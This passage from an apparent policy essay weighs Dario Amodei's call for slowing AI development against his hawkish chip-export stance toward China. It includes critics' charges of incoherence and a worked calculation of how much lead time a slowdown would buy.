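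Limits on speed have made less progress. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, Amodei was still proposing a speed limit as a principle for future laws.

### Pacing the world while treating China as the enemy

The Internet Governance Project calls it incoherent to ask for worldwide restraint while trying to keep chips from China and accusing China of theft. A global slowdown would need China to take part, but racing against it rewards speed. Bauschard finds a related contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that humans could lose control of AI but assumes that a powerful American AI would stay under American control.

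Amodei's defenders can answer that he wants democracies to use their lead to slow down, not to race as fast as possible. He also wants them to protect that lead with chip restrictions and to make agreements with China where they can verify compliance. Reagan signed a treaty with a government he considered dangerous, so a leader can consistently negotiate with an enemy.

The size of American companies' lead over Chinese companies limits how much time they can gain for safety work by slowing down. Suppose American companies are a year ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China catches up after two years, during which the Americans have made one year's worth of progress, so they have gained a year. Slowing down more would still gain them only a year, because China would catch up sooner. But if chip restrictions hold China to 80% of full speed, the Americans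 gain 20 months by dropping to half speed. And if Chinese companies advance partly by copying American models, slower American progress would hold them back too.

Hostile chip policy can therefore prolong a slowdown at home, which is probably the best answer to the charge of incoherence. But it also gives China a reason to distrust any offer of a joint slowdown.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires a deal with China. The United States might get enough time without China's help if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, a policy that makes China less willing to agree could lose more time than it gains.
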